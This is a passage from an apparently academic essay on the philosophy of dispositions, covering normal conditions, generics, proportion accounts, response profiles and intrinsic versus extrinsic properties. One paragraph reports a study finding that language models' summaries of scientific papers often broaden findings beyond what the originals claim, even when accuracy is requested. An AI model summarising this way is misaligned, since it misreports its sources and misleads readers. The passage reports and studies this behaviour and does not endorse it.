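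Taken literally, though, this makes bare claims too easy to defend. A salesman who calls a rickety ladder sturdy does not make his claim true by thinking only of the ladder leaning against the showroom wall. His claim has to hold under the conditions he can expect his customers to assume. Customers work these out from how people usually use ladders, what ladders are for and what would count as misuse. Frequency, function and freedom from interference are therefore better understood as clues to the intended conditions than as definitions of "normal", which is why each fits some cases and fails in others.

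There is also evidence that people mix these ideas. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked people how many hours of television a person watches in a day on average, how many it would be ideal to watch, and how many it is normal to watch. People put the average at about 4 hours, the ideal at about 2.5, and the normal amount at about 3. The normal amount also fell between the average and the ideal in other cases, including the number of students bullied in a middle school.

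Crespo, Karawani and Veltman (2018), in *Expressing Expectations*, describe the same mixture in the word "expect". A parent can expect a daughter to be home at eleven, in the sense of requiring it, without believing that she will be. They point out that people also mix the two senses, as when someone gets angry with a car that will not start. In their formal model, a single ordering of possible situations can represent either kind of expectation, with either the most normal or the best situations at the top.

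Bear and Knobe asked about amounts and kinds of things, not about the background conditions of a disposition. If their result carries over, two people could agree on every statistic about how often a colleague loses her temper and still disagree about whether she is patient. One might count an open-plan office as a normal condition, and the other might not, because they think nobody should have to work in one.

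### Content, presupposition or restriction

Even if two people agree on which conditions are normal, the clause could be part of what the speaker asserts, something the speaker takes for granted, or a limit on the cases under discussion. These options imply different verdicts when conditions are abnormal, as the table shows for the fragile vase in its padded crate.

| What the clause is | "It is fragile" | "It isn't fragile" |
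|---|---|---|
| An asserted condition: it would break if struck in normal conditions | True | False |
| A further assertion: conditions are normal, and it would break if struck | False | True |
| A presupposition that conditions are normal | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| A restriction to normal cases | True | False |

People who know about the crate still call the vase fragile and would correct anyone who denied it. This counts against reading the clause as a further assertion or as a presupposition.

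A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted whether the sentence is asserted or denied. "She has stopped smoking" and "she hasn't stopped smoking" both take for granted that she used to smoke. On the classical definition, a sentence is neither true nor false unless its presupposition is true. Crespo and colleagues instead say that a sentence presupposes something if a hearer can take in the sentence only if they already accept that thing. On their account too, a presupposition remains when the sentence is negated, qualified with "maybe" or turned into a question.

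This provides a test. It is odd to say "She never smoked. Has she stopped?" but ordinary to say "This vase is in a padded crate. Is it fragile?" or to end with "Maybe it's fragile" instead. So a speaker who calls the vase fragile does not take for granted that its present conditions are normal. She may still take for granted that there are some normal conditions for such a thing. If a sponge-like object were tough on the sea floor but crumbled at surface pressure, a sensible person asked whether it was fragile might refuse to say yes or no until she knew which pressure the questioner meant.

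The two options left in the table agree about the vase. A host who says "everyone has arrived" is talking about her guests, not all of humanity. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Szabó surveyed explanations of such limits in a 2000 paper that Fara cites. If "the vase is fragile" is restricted in the same way, it concerns only a certain range of cases, and what the vase would do outside that range doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

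A restriction and an asserted condition give different results when speakers have different cases in mind. If the clause belongs to the fixed meaning of "fragile", the designer and the construction worker contradict each other and one of them is wrong. If it restricts the cases under discussion, both can be right, as Turyn wanted. But the restriction would have to be flexible even within one sentence. Someone who says that everything in a room is fragile, meaning an egg, a chandelier and an old violin, has different handling in mind for each.

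Someone who says "it isn't fragile" normally means that the thing would survive ordinary knocks in general. Yet if "it is fragile" means that it would break in every relevant case, the denial should be true even if it would survive in only one. People are reluctant to say either of a dish that breaks in half of all ordinary falls, just as they are reluctant to say that the windows are open, or that they aren't, when half of them are. So even in normal conditions, a bare claim can seem neither true nor false when it holds in some cases and not in others.

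### Bare avowals of intention

If someone says "I'll come on Tuesday" and an earthquake then closes the roads, she has not carried out her intention, but it would be strange to say she acted against it. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, argues that most statements of intention mention no condition but are conditional in their "deep structure". Even people who promise to do something "at all costs" seldom mean that they would die to do it.

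Ferrero's examples come from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, in which Donna Elvira vows to tear out her seducer's heart if she finds him and he does not return to her. Finding him is an enabling condition, because she cannot kill him otherwise. His failure to return is a restrictive condition, because it limits when she means to act. She leaves many other conditions unstated. For example, his return would have to be sincere, and she might refuse to take him back if he turned out to be a serial killer. These conditions belong to her intention even if she has never thought of them, because they would affect what she did if they arose and how she answered if asked about them.

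Nobody could complete such a list, so Ferrero represents the unlisted conditions by two placeholders:

x intends to [PRE P₁ … Pₘ & FEASIBLE] (φ IF C₁ … Cₙ & ADVISABLE)

Here φ is the action, the Ps are enabling conditions and the Cs are restrictive ones. Ferrero says the placeholder "if advisable" stands for the agent's readiness to replace it with specific conditions when circumstances or other people demand them. The phrase would be as empty as "unless it doesn't" if it let her drop the plan on a whim, and Ferrero agrees that "I'll do it unless I change my mind" can undo the intention it announces. Similarly, the unstated "under normal conditions" in a bare claim has content if speakers can say, when challenged, why a given case does or does not count.

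An agent cannot carry out a conditional intention by making its condition false. A nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if he is alive tomorrow does not carry out that intention by killing him. Ferrero says that when the condition can no longer be met, the intention becomes moot and no longer guides the agent. This resembles the "neither true nor false" row of the table, which did not fit the vase. The difference seems to arise because a plan for Tuesday concerns one occasion, whereas fragility concerns what would happen on many possible occasions, and the crate does not change those possibilities.

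Intentions are like fragility in another respect. Ferrero denies that a conditional intention is suspended until its condition holds. Elvira has already committed herself and must not, for instance, retire to a place where she could never find Don Giovanni. Ferrero contrasts her with a person who would form an intention only if something happened. The statue that comes to dinner in the opera may already intend to dine with Don Giovanni if invited, or it may have no such intention until it is invited. The same difference of scope separated the fragile glass from the racquetball.

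### Habituals and generics

Everyday language has many other sentences that tolerate exceptions. "John walks to school" is a habitual, which describes what someone or something regularly does. It can be true although he gets a lift in bad weather, but not if he usually goes by car. Fara used habituals to define dispositions:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C.

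A poison kills when swallowed, unless an antidote follows. The words "in virtue of" exclude coincidences. It may happen to rain whenever a certain man leaves his house, but this has nothing to do with how he or the weather is disposed to behave.

Fara held that a habitual is true if every exception to it is a permissible one. If the situation it describes never arises, its truth depends on the nearest possibilities in which that situation does arise. So it is false that an unused toaster oven crushes oranges when switched on, even though it has never failed to crush one. He also denied that habituals are conditionals with a word like "normally" attached.

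Yli-Vakkuri shows that on Fara's own account they are equivalent to just that. Let S(c) mean that the stimulus occurs in case c, R(c) that the response does, and P(c) that c is a permissible exception. Leaving aside the step about nearby possibilities, Fara's condition is:

∀c [(S(c) ∧ ¬R(c)) → P(c)]

By elementary logic, this is the same as:

∀c [¬P(c) → (S(c) → R(c))]

The response follows the stimulus in every case that is not a permissible exception. Including nearby possibilities turns the inner "if" into a "would" statement, and the result is a conditional with an "other things being equal" clause. Specifying which things must be equal now means specifying which exceptions are permissible.

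Fara could refuse to analyse habituals further, but Yli-Vakkuri argues that masks would then be counterexamples to the definition. Suppose Mary is disposed to smoke when she gets home, but her housemates confiscate her cigarettes every evening. It is then false that she smokes when she gets home, so the definition wrongly implies that she has no disposition to do so.

The comparison with habituals still helps answer the charge of triviality. People easily recognise that "John walks to school" is false of a boy whose parents drive him every day. So if habituals are equivalent to conditionals with a saving clause, those conditionals cannot all be trivially true. The charge of circularity remains, because nobody has said what makes an exception permissible without relying on a prior idea of the habit.

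Generics such as "tigers have stripes" describe kinds, as habituals describe individuals. Bernhard Nickel explains generics in terms of normality in *Between Logic and the World* (2016). On his account, "As are F" is true if there is some way of being a normal A such that all As that are normal in that way are F. He allows more than one way because of sentences like "elephants live in Africa and Asia". No elephant lives on both continents, but living in Africa is one way for an elephant to be normal with respect to where it lives, and living in Asia is another. This account would let the designer and the construction worker both be right about the television, because being dropped in a living room and being dropped on a building site could each be normal in its own way.

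Crespo and colleagues focus more on how generics change what a hearer expects than on when generics are true. Someone who accepts that birds can fly, and knows only that Tweety is a bird, will expect Tweety to fly. If she also accepts that penguins are birds that cannot fly, and learns that Tweety is a penguin, she will expect Tweety not to fly, because the more specific rule takes precedence. If being a penguin is only one of the likely possibilities, she can't conclude whether Tweety flies. If it is a remote possibility, she can ignore it and still expect Tweety to fly.

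The pattern fits bare claims about people quite well. A hearer who accepts that a woman is patient will expect her to stay calm in a long queue. If he learns that she has not slept for three nights, and he thinks exhaustion makes even patient people snap, he will give up that expectation. If he only thinks it quite likely that she has not slept, he should expect neither calm nor temper. The bare claim is therefore most useful to hearers who can assume that conditions are normal, though its truth does not depend on this.

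The subject matter can also narrow a generic. Crespo and colleagues observe that "Dutchmen are good sailors" doesn't lead anyone to expect a Dutch accountant to sail well, because it only concerns Dutchmen who sail. Similarly, "fire extinguishers put out fires" only concerns extinguishers that someone uses on a fire, so unused ones are not exceptions.

### How hearers take bare statements

Listeners have to work out the limits a speaker leaves unstated, and experiments suggest they often assume too few. These experiments concern claims about kinds and research findings, not about individuals such as a glass or a patient woman.

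Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, used invented animals so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In one task, they told participants what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers and asked whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. People often accepted the sentence even when the figure was only 10% or 30%. In the other task, participants read the generic sentence and estimated that nearly all lorches had purple feathers. People also accepted generic sentences more readily when the property was dangerous or distinctive.

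Generics can therefore inflate a claim as it passes from one person to the next. A speaker who knows that 30% of lorches have purple feathers can truthfully say, by her own standards, that lorches have purple feathers, and her hearer will conclude that almost all of them do. The same might happen with conditions. Someone who has seen a device work in three settings might call it reliable, and a customer might take this to cover every setting he can think of. These experiments did not test that possibility, because participants judged only how many animals had a feature.

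Scientists often state their findings in this form. DeJesus and colleagues (2019), in *Generic Language in Scientific Communication*, analysed 1,149 articles from 11 psychology journals and found that 89% contained at least one generic statement of results in the title, highlights or abstract. Articles with larger samples were no more likely to use them, and most articles did not mention sample demographics in those places. In three further studies with a total of 1,578 participants, readers judged results in generic language to be more important and more widely applicable than similar results in more limited language.

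A summary can remove limits that the original paper stated. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as a past-tense finding about a study's participants becoming a present-tense generalisation about people. Most of the models produced broader claims than the originals even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models have since replaced those ten, so the rates may have changed. A reader who sees only "the drug reduces pain" cannot tell whether the original paper left out the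 limits or a summary removed them.

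## How much of the range of conditions must be covered

Agreeing on which conditions are normal doesn't settle how often something must break under those conditions to count as fragile, as with the dish that breaks in half of all ordinary falls. Requiring a fragile thing to break in every case is too strict, but requiring only that it break in some cases is too weak.

### Achilles' heels

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, imagined a concrete block that withstands almost any treatment but has what they called an Achilles' heel. If it falls onto a particular corner at just the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it apart. Nobody would call the block fragile because of this weak spot.

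The block is a problem for philosophers who deal with finks and masks by making the stimulus more specific. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, repeats an example of the kind of stimulus they might specify. On this approach, a fragile thing would break if it fell exactly one metre on Earth, through a medium about as dense as air, onto a surface of a stated hardness. This rules out foam packing. But the fall that destroys the block may fit the description exactly, in which case the block counts as fragile.

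Adding more detail doesn't help. The fatal fall involves no interference, only an unlucky angle, so there is nothing abnormal to exclude. And the more exactly a description specifies one fall, the less a thing's behaviour in that fall reveals about the rest of its response profile.

Conversely, a crystal glass might survive precisely the fall described and still be fragile, like Hájek's glass with a strong patch. So breaking in one precisely described case is not enough to make an object fragile, and a fragile object need not break in all of them.

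Bonevac, Dever and Sosa replied in 2011 that a counterexample like the block may refute some conditional analyses without refuting the whole approach. Similarly, Edmund Gettier's cases showed that justified true belief is not always knowledge, without ruling out that some list of conditions could define knowledge. They also argued that the objection relies on an optional assumption about "would" statements, called centring. In its usual form, centring implies that no other possible situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself.

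Suppose the block actually falls on its weak corner and breaks. Given centring, that is enough to make "it would break if it fell" true. Without centring, the statement's truth could depend on more typical falls, which the block survives. But giving up centring would also allow "the glass would break if struck" to be true of a glass that someone has just struck without breaking it.

### Why fragility needs degrees

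A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler. The simple conditional analysis cannot express this, because "it would break if dropped" may be true of both and cannot be truer of one than the other. The standard for "fragile" also shifts with context. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, notes that something may count as fragile in aeronautics but not in ordinary life. This is easy to explain if things can be ranked by fragility and the context determines how fragile something must be to count as "fragile".

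Ranking things' fragility by the smallest blow that would break them leaves out other ways fragile things break. An old parchment crumbles at a touch, a wooden chair splits when moved to a warmer or colder room, and a soprano's high note may shatter a glass. Vetter argues that any single conditional therefore faces a dilemma. If it covers only hammer blows, the glass that shatters at a high note doesn't count as showing its fragility, but if it covers any kind of stress, it is false of many fragile things, since a vase can survive a change of temperature.

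The same dilemma arises within a single kind of stimulus, even without finks or masks. Suppose one glass breaks under any blow above 5 newtons and another under any blow above 20. If the stimulus for fragility is a blow above 20 newtons, the first glass does not show its fragility when it breaks at 8. If the stimulus is any blow at all, neither glass would reliably break, because a tap of 1 newton would break neither.

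### The proportion account

Manley and Wasserman's solution is to count cases:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is one way for the stimulus to occur, with every detail that causally affects the outcome specified, such as the height, the angle, the floor and any sorcerer in the room. In terms of the response profile, the account concerns what share of all the conditions in which the glass is dropped end in breakage.

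The crystal glass would break in enough cases to be fragile, but the block would not. One thing is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finks and masks need no special treatment either. A glass in a padded crate would still break in many of the cases where something strikes it, because those cases include all the ones without a crate. The account can therefore do without the phrase "other things being equal" and avoid the objection that the phrase makes it empty.

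The account also covers dispositions without any particular stimulus. A loquacious man talks when he is happy or sad, in company or alone, so every situation counts as a C-case for him. An early version of the account required the behaviour in "most" cases, which was too strong. In one of Manley and Wasserman's examples, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, though he does so on only about a third of evenings. The account therefore uses a vaguer requirement, that the behaviour occur in a "suitable" proportion of cases.

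Vetter asks what a "suitable" proportion has to be suitable for. She estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it. If fragility is instead a disposition to break, with every situation counted, the figure might be under 1%, since glasses spend most of their time safely in cupboards. Fred's figure is about a third. "Suitable" can therefore mean almost anything between "at least one" and "all", so a hearer learns little from it.

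Defenders could point to "tall", which is meaningful even though the standard for men is very different from the standard for buildings. People rank things by height and draw a line where it is useful. This reply works well for "fragile", where the ranking is familiar. It helps less with a disposition like Fred's, since few people have any prior idea how often a man must turn violent before he counts as disposed to violence.

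Chance raises a different problem. Bonevac, Dever and Sosa argued that a minor variant of the block defeats the proportion account itself, and Vetter has another variant. Vetter's glass, like Hájek's chancy one, has a 99% chance of breaking in any given fall but might survive. On the usual understanding of "would", it is therefore not true of any fall that the glass would break, so its score is zero, the same as an anvil's.

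Her remedy is to describe each case so fully that it includes the outcome. Each case is then an entire possible history of the world, centred on the glass at a certain time, and the glass breaks in about 99% of these histories. According to *Dispositions and Powers*, Manley and Wasserman objected that the possible histories may not exist in the right numbers. If an electron is half as likely to curve upwards as not, there would have to be exactly twice as many histories in which it doesn't as in which it does. Nothing guarantees this ratio, and duplicates can't correct it if histories that are exactly alike are the same history. Manley and Wasserman preferred to weight the cases by their chances rather than simply count them.

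### Fragility as the possibility of breaking

Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, proposes defining a disposition by its manifestation alone, without a stimulus. On her view, "x is disposed to M", where M is the manifestation, is closer to "x can M" than to any "if" statement. Her evidence is that adjectives such as "fragile", "soluble" and "irascible" specify only the manifestation, and that their endings usually mean "can". The Oxford English Dictionary uses no conditional when it explains "fragile" partly as "easily destroyed" and "soluble" as "capable of being melted or dissolved".

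Whether a vase is fragile depends on what could happen to it in different surroundings while its own constitution stays the same, so a vase in a crate can still be fragile. But a fragile thing must be able to break *easily*, since even steel bridges can break.

Vetter holds that how easily a thing breaks depends partly on the proportion of possible cases in which it breaks. A fragile thing breaks in more cases than a sturdy one, although even a champagne glass breaks in only a few. It isn't enough that a thing breaks in some possible situation close enough to a normal one, because the concrete block would then count as breaking easily, since the fall that breaks it may be as normal as any other.

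Some words do express plain possibility. A thing is breakable if it would break in even one case, so a brick that breaks once was breakable, but it was not necessarily fragile. The concrete block is likewise both sturdy and breakable. Calling something unbreakable is a very strong claim, because it means that the thing would survive in *every* case.

Because Vetter's account leaves out the stimulus, it avoids the dilemma about hammers and sopranos, but it has trouble with someone who is disposed to sneeze when near flowers. If the whole phrase "sneeze when near flowers" describes the manifestation, the claim becomes that she could be someone who sneezes near flowers, which is true of anyone who could develop an allergy. This is like calling the racquetball on the court fragile because it would be fragile after being cooled in liquid nitrogen. Like Hájek, Vetter regards "disposed to … if …"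 as a philosophers' phrase and gives little weight to intuitions about it. Still, many people sneeze near flowers and nowhere else, and an account of dispositions should be able to describe them.

*Dispositions and Powers* credits Wildman with another objection, which involves two venomous snakes. One evolved naturally and is more dangerous to humans. The other is cybernetic and could exist only if humans built it. Many possible worlds contain the natural snake but no humans for it to harm, while every world with the cybernetic snake contains humans. The cybernetic snake might therefore harm people in a larger share of the worlds where it exists, without being more venomous. Counting only cases in which the snake bites someone would solve this, but a bite is a stimulus condition.

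### Weighing infinitely many cases

Both accounts need to compare shares of an infinite set, which can't be done by counting its members. There are as many points between the 1-metre and 2-metre marks on a tape measure as between the 2-metre and 100-metre marks, although the second stretch is 98 times as long. Likewise, a tumbler may break in as many possible falls as a champagne glass does.

Length solves the problem for the ruler, so Manley and Wasserman hoped that some similar measure would solve it for C-cases. They considered a standard measure from physics on the possible states of a system, and objective probabilities, but had doubts about both. Choosing a measure is difficult because a set of falls has more than one natural measure. Consider falls from up to 2 metres and a glass that breaks in any fall from above 0.5 metres. If equal ranges of height have equal weight, the glass breaks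 in 75% of falls. But impact speed grows with the square root of the height, so a fall from 0.5 metres ends at half the speed of a fall from 2 metres. If equal ranges of impact speed have equal weight, the glass breaks in only 50% of falls.

It also matters where the range stops. If falls from every height up to ten kilometres counted equally, most tumblers and most bricks would break in nearly all cases, so the heights at which people normally hold things must count for far more.

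Vetter would replace the infinite set with a finite selection of cases that are as varied as possible. She supports this by comparing two people. Ann loses her temper whenever anyone shouts at her, even slightly, but never otherwise. Betty sometimes loses hers when people shout, stare, politely ask her to wait or fail to give her the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry in about the same share of cases, Betty seems more irascible because her anger is harder to avoid. In a varied selection, shouting is only one of many kinds of situation, so the share of cases in which Ann gets angry drops.

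Vetter accepts that more than one selection of situations may be equally varied. She thinks this is harmless as long as the selections agree wherever people have firm opinions, because words like "irascible" are vague anyway. But choosing a varied selection requires some idea of how different two situations are. Betty's score depends on whether being stared at and being asked to wait count as one kind of provocation or two, so choosing how to categorize situations amounts to choosing how to weight them.

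*Dispositions and Powers* raises a problem that no choice of weights can solve. Anything deforms at least slightly under pressure, so every object deforms in 100% of cases. Yet one object can be twice as malleable as another. To capture this difference, the profile has to record how much an object deforms in each case, not just whether it does.

### From a profile to an unconditional claim

Suppose, then, that a response profile gives a number b(x, c) for each condition c, such as a depth of dent or a rate of success. A claim with no conditions in it has to compress all these numbers. With t for the required standard and w(c) for the weight of each condition, where the weights add up to 1, the main options are:

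- x meets the standard in every condition: b(x, c) ≥ t for all c.
- x meets it on a weighted average: Σ w(c) b(x, c) ≥ t.
- x meets it in the worst case: the lowest value of b(x, c) is at least t.

Saying that a system meets a fixed standard in every condition is equivalent to saying that it meets the standard in its worst condition. The two kinds of claim differ when they compare systems. "X does better than Y in every condition" compares X and Y under the same condition each time, whereas "X's worst is better than Y's worst" may compare X on ice with Y in fog.

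An imaginary driver, X, avoids accidents on 99% of test runs on dry road and 60% on ice. Another imaginary driver, Y, avoids them on 95% of runs on dry road and 90% on ice.

| | Driver X | Driver Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 99% | 95% |
| Ice | 60% | 90% |
| Average if 95% of runs are dry | 97.05% | 94.75% |
| Average if half are dry | 79.5% | 92.5% |
| Worst case | 60% | 90% |

Neither driver is better in every condition. Y is better in the worst case, and on average it depends on the weather. If p is the share of dry runs, X gains 4 percentage points over Y on that share and loses 30 on the rest. The two averages are equal when

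0.04p = 0.30(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.30/0.34, or about 88%. Above that X is better on average, and below it Y is. An employer in Sicily and one in northern Norway could watch the same test runs and truthfully report opposite results about who avoids more accidents.

Accident records can mislead when X and Y drive in different conditions. If X drives on dry roads 95% of the time and Y only 20%, X will complete about 97% of its runs without an accident and Y about 91%. X looks better, but on Y's routes it would complete only about 68% without an accident. Psychologists who average a person's behaviour over situations must also choose how much weight to give each situation, as must epistemologists who ask how reliable a way of forming beliefs is.

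A worst-case claim needs no weights, but it depends heavily on which conditions are listed. Adding a condition that accounts for a thousandth of all runs, such as sudden brake failure, can change either driver's average by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it could bring the worst case down to nearly zero. Dividing the conditions more finely can also lower the worst case. "Ice" covers both gentle and sharp bends, so X's 60% is already an average over the two. Splitting ice into the two kinds of bend, and dividing its weight to match, leaves the overall average unchanged, but the worst case stays the same or falls. If the conditions are divided as finely as Vetter's fully described cases, every run either ends in an accident or doesn't, and a single accident makes the worst case zero.

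Worst-case claims therefore need a list of conditions at a suitable level of detail, and averages need weights. The averages agree in one situation, however, whatever the weights:

The inequality Σ w(c) b(x, c) ≥ Σ w(c) b(y, c) holds for every choice of weights if and only if b(x, c) ≥ b(y, c) for every condition c.

If driver X does at least as well as driver Y in every condition, X's weighted average will be at least as high as Y's, whatever weights are applied to both. If Y does better in even one condition, putting enough weight on that condition gives Y the higher average. Mathematicians say that one profile of results dominates another when it is at least as good in every condition and better in at least one. A dominated driver's worst result also cannot be better than the other driver's worst result.

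People can rank a champagne glass and a tumbler by fragility without first settling how to measure an infinite set of conditions. Suppose the champagne glass breaks in any fall from above 0.4 metres and the tumbler in any fall from above 0.5. Every fall that breaks the tumbler would also break the champagne glass, so the champagne glass is more fragile whether falls are measured by height or by speed. This reasoning can't rank a parchment that crumbles at a touch but survives a fall against a glass that survives a touch but breaks in a fall, because neither breaks in all the conditions that break the other. Someone must first decide how much touching and falling matter.

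People do not always need exact weights to rank two drivers, even when the drivers' profiles cross. An employer who knows that at least 90% of her routes are dry can prefer X on average, because X ranks higher under every weighting she considers possible, even though Y is better on ice.

### Crossing profiles in biology

Biologists call a genotype's response profile its norm of reaction, a term Richard Woltereck introduced in 1909 in his work on water fleas. The norm describes what organism develops from the genotype in each environment. An organism grows up only once, so researchers can't observe much of its norm directly and have to raise genetic copies in different environments.

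The botanists Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey compared yarrow plants (*Achillea*) at three altitudes in California. In an example that the geneticist Richard Lewontin retold in *The Triple Helix* (2000), they cut each of seven plants into three pieces and planted one piece at 30 metres above sea level, one at 1,400 metres and one at 3,050 metres. The plant that grew tallest at both the lowest and highest sites did worst of the seven at the middle one. Because each plant had only one cutting at each site, chance differences between cuttings may explain some of the reversals, but the results don't support ranking the genotypes by height without specifying the altitude.

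Geneticists often divide the variation in a population into a part associated with genes and a part associated with environments. Lewontin's *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) argues that the average difference between two genotypes in such a study depends on the environments in which that population lives. If the genotypes' norms of reaction cross, a different mix of environments can shrink the difference or reverse it.

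The average is still useful to a farmer whose fields resemble those in the study, but it can mislead one who farms higher up the mountain. This is less likely if one variety outgrew the other at all three sites, though most altitudes would still be untested.

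## Whether the property belongs to the thing or to the thing in its surroundings

Two cuttings from the same yarrow plant are nearly identical when a botanist plants them, and they have the same norm of reaction. If one is planted near sea level and the other halfway up a mountain, "this will grow tall" may be true of the lower cutting and false of the higher one. That claim describes a cutting in a particular place, whereas the norm of reaction belongs to the cutting wherever it is.

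Philosophers call a property intrinsic if any perfect duplicate of the thing would share it whatever its surroundings, and extrinsic otherwise. Shape and mass are intrinsic, while being an aunt is extrinsic because a woman's duplicate might have no nieces or nephews. The duplicate can be hypothetical, or it can be the thing itself at another time, provided nothing in the thing has changed.

### The case for intrinsic dispositions

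Many philosophers have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis relied on this thesis in *Finkish Dispositions* when he argued that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, though he applied it only to duplicates governed by the same laws of nature. He needs this restriction because a duplicate of a fragile glass might not be fragile under different laws. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a blow would only bend the duplicate for a moment. Some philosophers think that a property gives things the same dispositions in every possible world. For them the restriction is unnecessary, because a duplicate that isn't fragile is impossible.

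The main argument for the thesis compares the packed glass with an exact duplicate left on a table. The duplicate is plainly fragile, and nobody thinks that unpacking a glass makes it fragile, so the packed glass must be fragile too.

This is good evidence about fragility, but one example can't establish a thesis about every disposition. Lewis didn't claim to have proved the thesis. He described a conflict between two attractive ideas, the simple conditional analysis and the principle about duplicates, and judged the principle more compelling.

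### Keys, weights and harbour towns

Sydney Shoemaker pointed out in 1980 that his front-door key could lose its disposition to open his front door without itself changing, if a locksmith fitted a different lock. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that many dispositions are like this, including weight, visibility, recognizability and vulnerability.

An astronaut with a mass of 80 kilograms presses on a scale with a force of about 785 newtons on Earth and about 130 on the Moon. A film star is recognizable in London, but her exact duplicate would not be recognizable on an island where nobody had seen her films. A harbour town becomes vulnerable when its ally's fleet sails away, even though nothing inside the town has changed.

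For McKitrick's argument to work, each example must be a disposition that a duplicate could lack. It is hard to deny that a duplicate could lack the astronaut's weight or the film star's recognizability. "Visible" and "vulnerable" are less clear, because people also use these words in a way that ignores the surroundings. An astronomer who says that Neptune is not visible to the naked eye means that it is too faint to see even on a cloudless night. A doctor may call a premature baby vulnerable even in the best intensive care unit, just as a glass is still fragile when it is packed. McKitrick needs the other use, as when a general says that the town is no longer vulnerable because the fleet has returned.

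Whether these properties are dispositions depends on the definition. As Park reports in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017), McKitrick requires a manifestation, circumstances in which it occurs, a "would" statement that is true of the object, and an openly dispositional phrase that refers to the disposition. Shoemaker would not have accepted that his key meets the last condition, because he thought that "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" fails to express a genuine property. That view may be tolerable for the key, but a similar view of weight is harder to accept because people routinely measure weight, for example when they check in a suitcase.

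George Molnar's more moderate reply is that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type. A new lock on Shoemaker's door doesn't affect this disposition, which can therefore be intrinsic. The same reply works for the other examples if the stimulus condition includes enough of the surroundings.

| Claim | What could make it false without changing the thing | Underlying intrinsic disposition |
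|---|---|---|
| The key opens the front door | A new lock | To open locks of a certain type |
| The astronaut weighs 785 newtons | A trip to the Moon | To press on a scale with a force equal to mass times local gravity |
| The Moon is visible tonight | Cloud | To be visible, when sunlit, to anyone with a clear view |
| The film star is recognizable | Everyone forgetting her films | To be recognizable to people who remember her face |
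| The town is vulnerable | The return of the fleet | To fall if attacked with no outside help |

The response profile shows how the last column is related to the first. Divide each condition c into a stimulus s and surroundings e, and let e(x) be the surroundings that x is actually in. Then there are two different claims to make about x:

- b(x, s and e) = M, for some stated surroundings e.
- b(x, s and e(x)) = M.

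Duplicates under the same laws would behave alike in any fully specified condition, so they have the same profile, and any claim with stated surroundings is true of both or of neither. A claim about their actual surroundings can be true of one and false of the other, because e(x) may differ between them.

Each of McKitrick's examples combines an intrinsic disposition with a fact about where the thing is. This doesn't show that the extrinsic disposition is unreal. When a locksmith changes the lock on a door, the key keeps its intrinsic disposition but loses its power to open that door, so the two can't be the same property. The lost power is the one that matters to someone trying to get in. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic is false, and this seems right if ordinary talk about weight and vulnerability counts as talk about dispositions.

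Park disagrees, and proposes that an object has a disposition if and only if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain manner. He considers this simpler than McKitrick's definition, and he thinks it fits the intuition that a thing would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. That intuition is strong for a glass but much weaker for recognizability, since a film star alone in the universe would have nobody to recognize her. Park's definition also doesn't exclude extrinsic dispositions by itself. If the other object can be a particular door, then "it would open that door" is true of the key only before the locksmith's visit.

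Even if some dispositions are extrinsic, what explains them might always be intrinsic. Contessa separates these two theses in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* (2012). A key's disposition to open a particular door is extrinsic, but the key turns the lock because of its shape, which is intrinsic.

The sorcerer case still counts against the simple conditional analysis even though the general thesis fails. Choi argued that Lewis needed the thesis to strengthen Martin's counterexamples, but Lewis needs only the narrower premise that *fragility* is intrinsic, which the example of the glass on the table directly supports.

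### Dispositions that come in pairs

Which thing has the disposition is sometimes partly a matter of choice. Lewis considered a coloured disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the system made up of Lewis and the disc is disposed to respond when its parts meet. As long as nothing interferes, the choice makes no difference.

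The distinction matters in a case invented by Saul Kripke. "Killer yellow" is a shade that, because of a quirk in human nerves, would instantly kill anyone who saw it, so nobody would ever have a sensation of yellow from a disc of that colour. Lewis answered that the observer's disposition to respond is finkish, because seeing the disc would destroy it, while the disc's own disposition is unaffected. On his account, the disc is disposed to affect an observer who kept his disposition to respond, but this is never manifested because observers always lose that disposition when they see the disc.

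A locksmith has to make the same distinction when a door won't open. The key may have worn down or the lock may have rusted, and "they don't work together" is true either way.

### Conditional and extrinsic are different notions

A claim can describe either the thing alone or the thing in its surroundings, whether or not it contains an "if".

| | Intrinsic property | Extrinsic property |
|---|---|---|
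| No condition stated | "The coin is round" | "The coin is in a drawer" |
| Condition stated | "The glass would break if struck while unpacked" | "The key would open the front door if someone turned it" |

A condition can refer to surroundings without requiring the thing to be in them. The claim that the glass would break if struck without packing mentions a blow and the absence of packing, which are both outside the glass, yet it is true of every duplicate of the glass, including those in crates. "The town is vulnerable" states no condition, but it can become false because a fleet fifty miles away would defend the town. Adding a condition can therefore turn a claim about a thing in its surroundings into a claim about the thing itself. "The town would fall if attacked without outside help" remains true when the fleet returns.

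### "For whom?"

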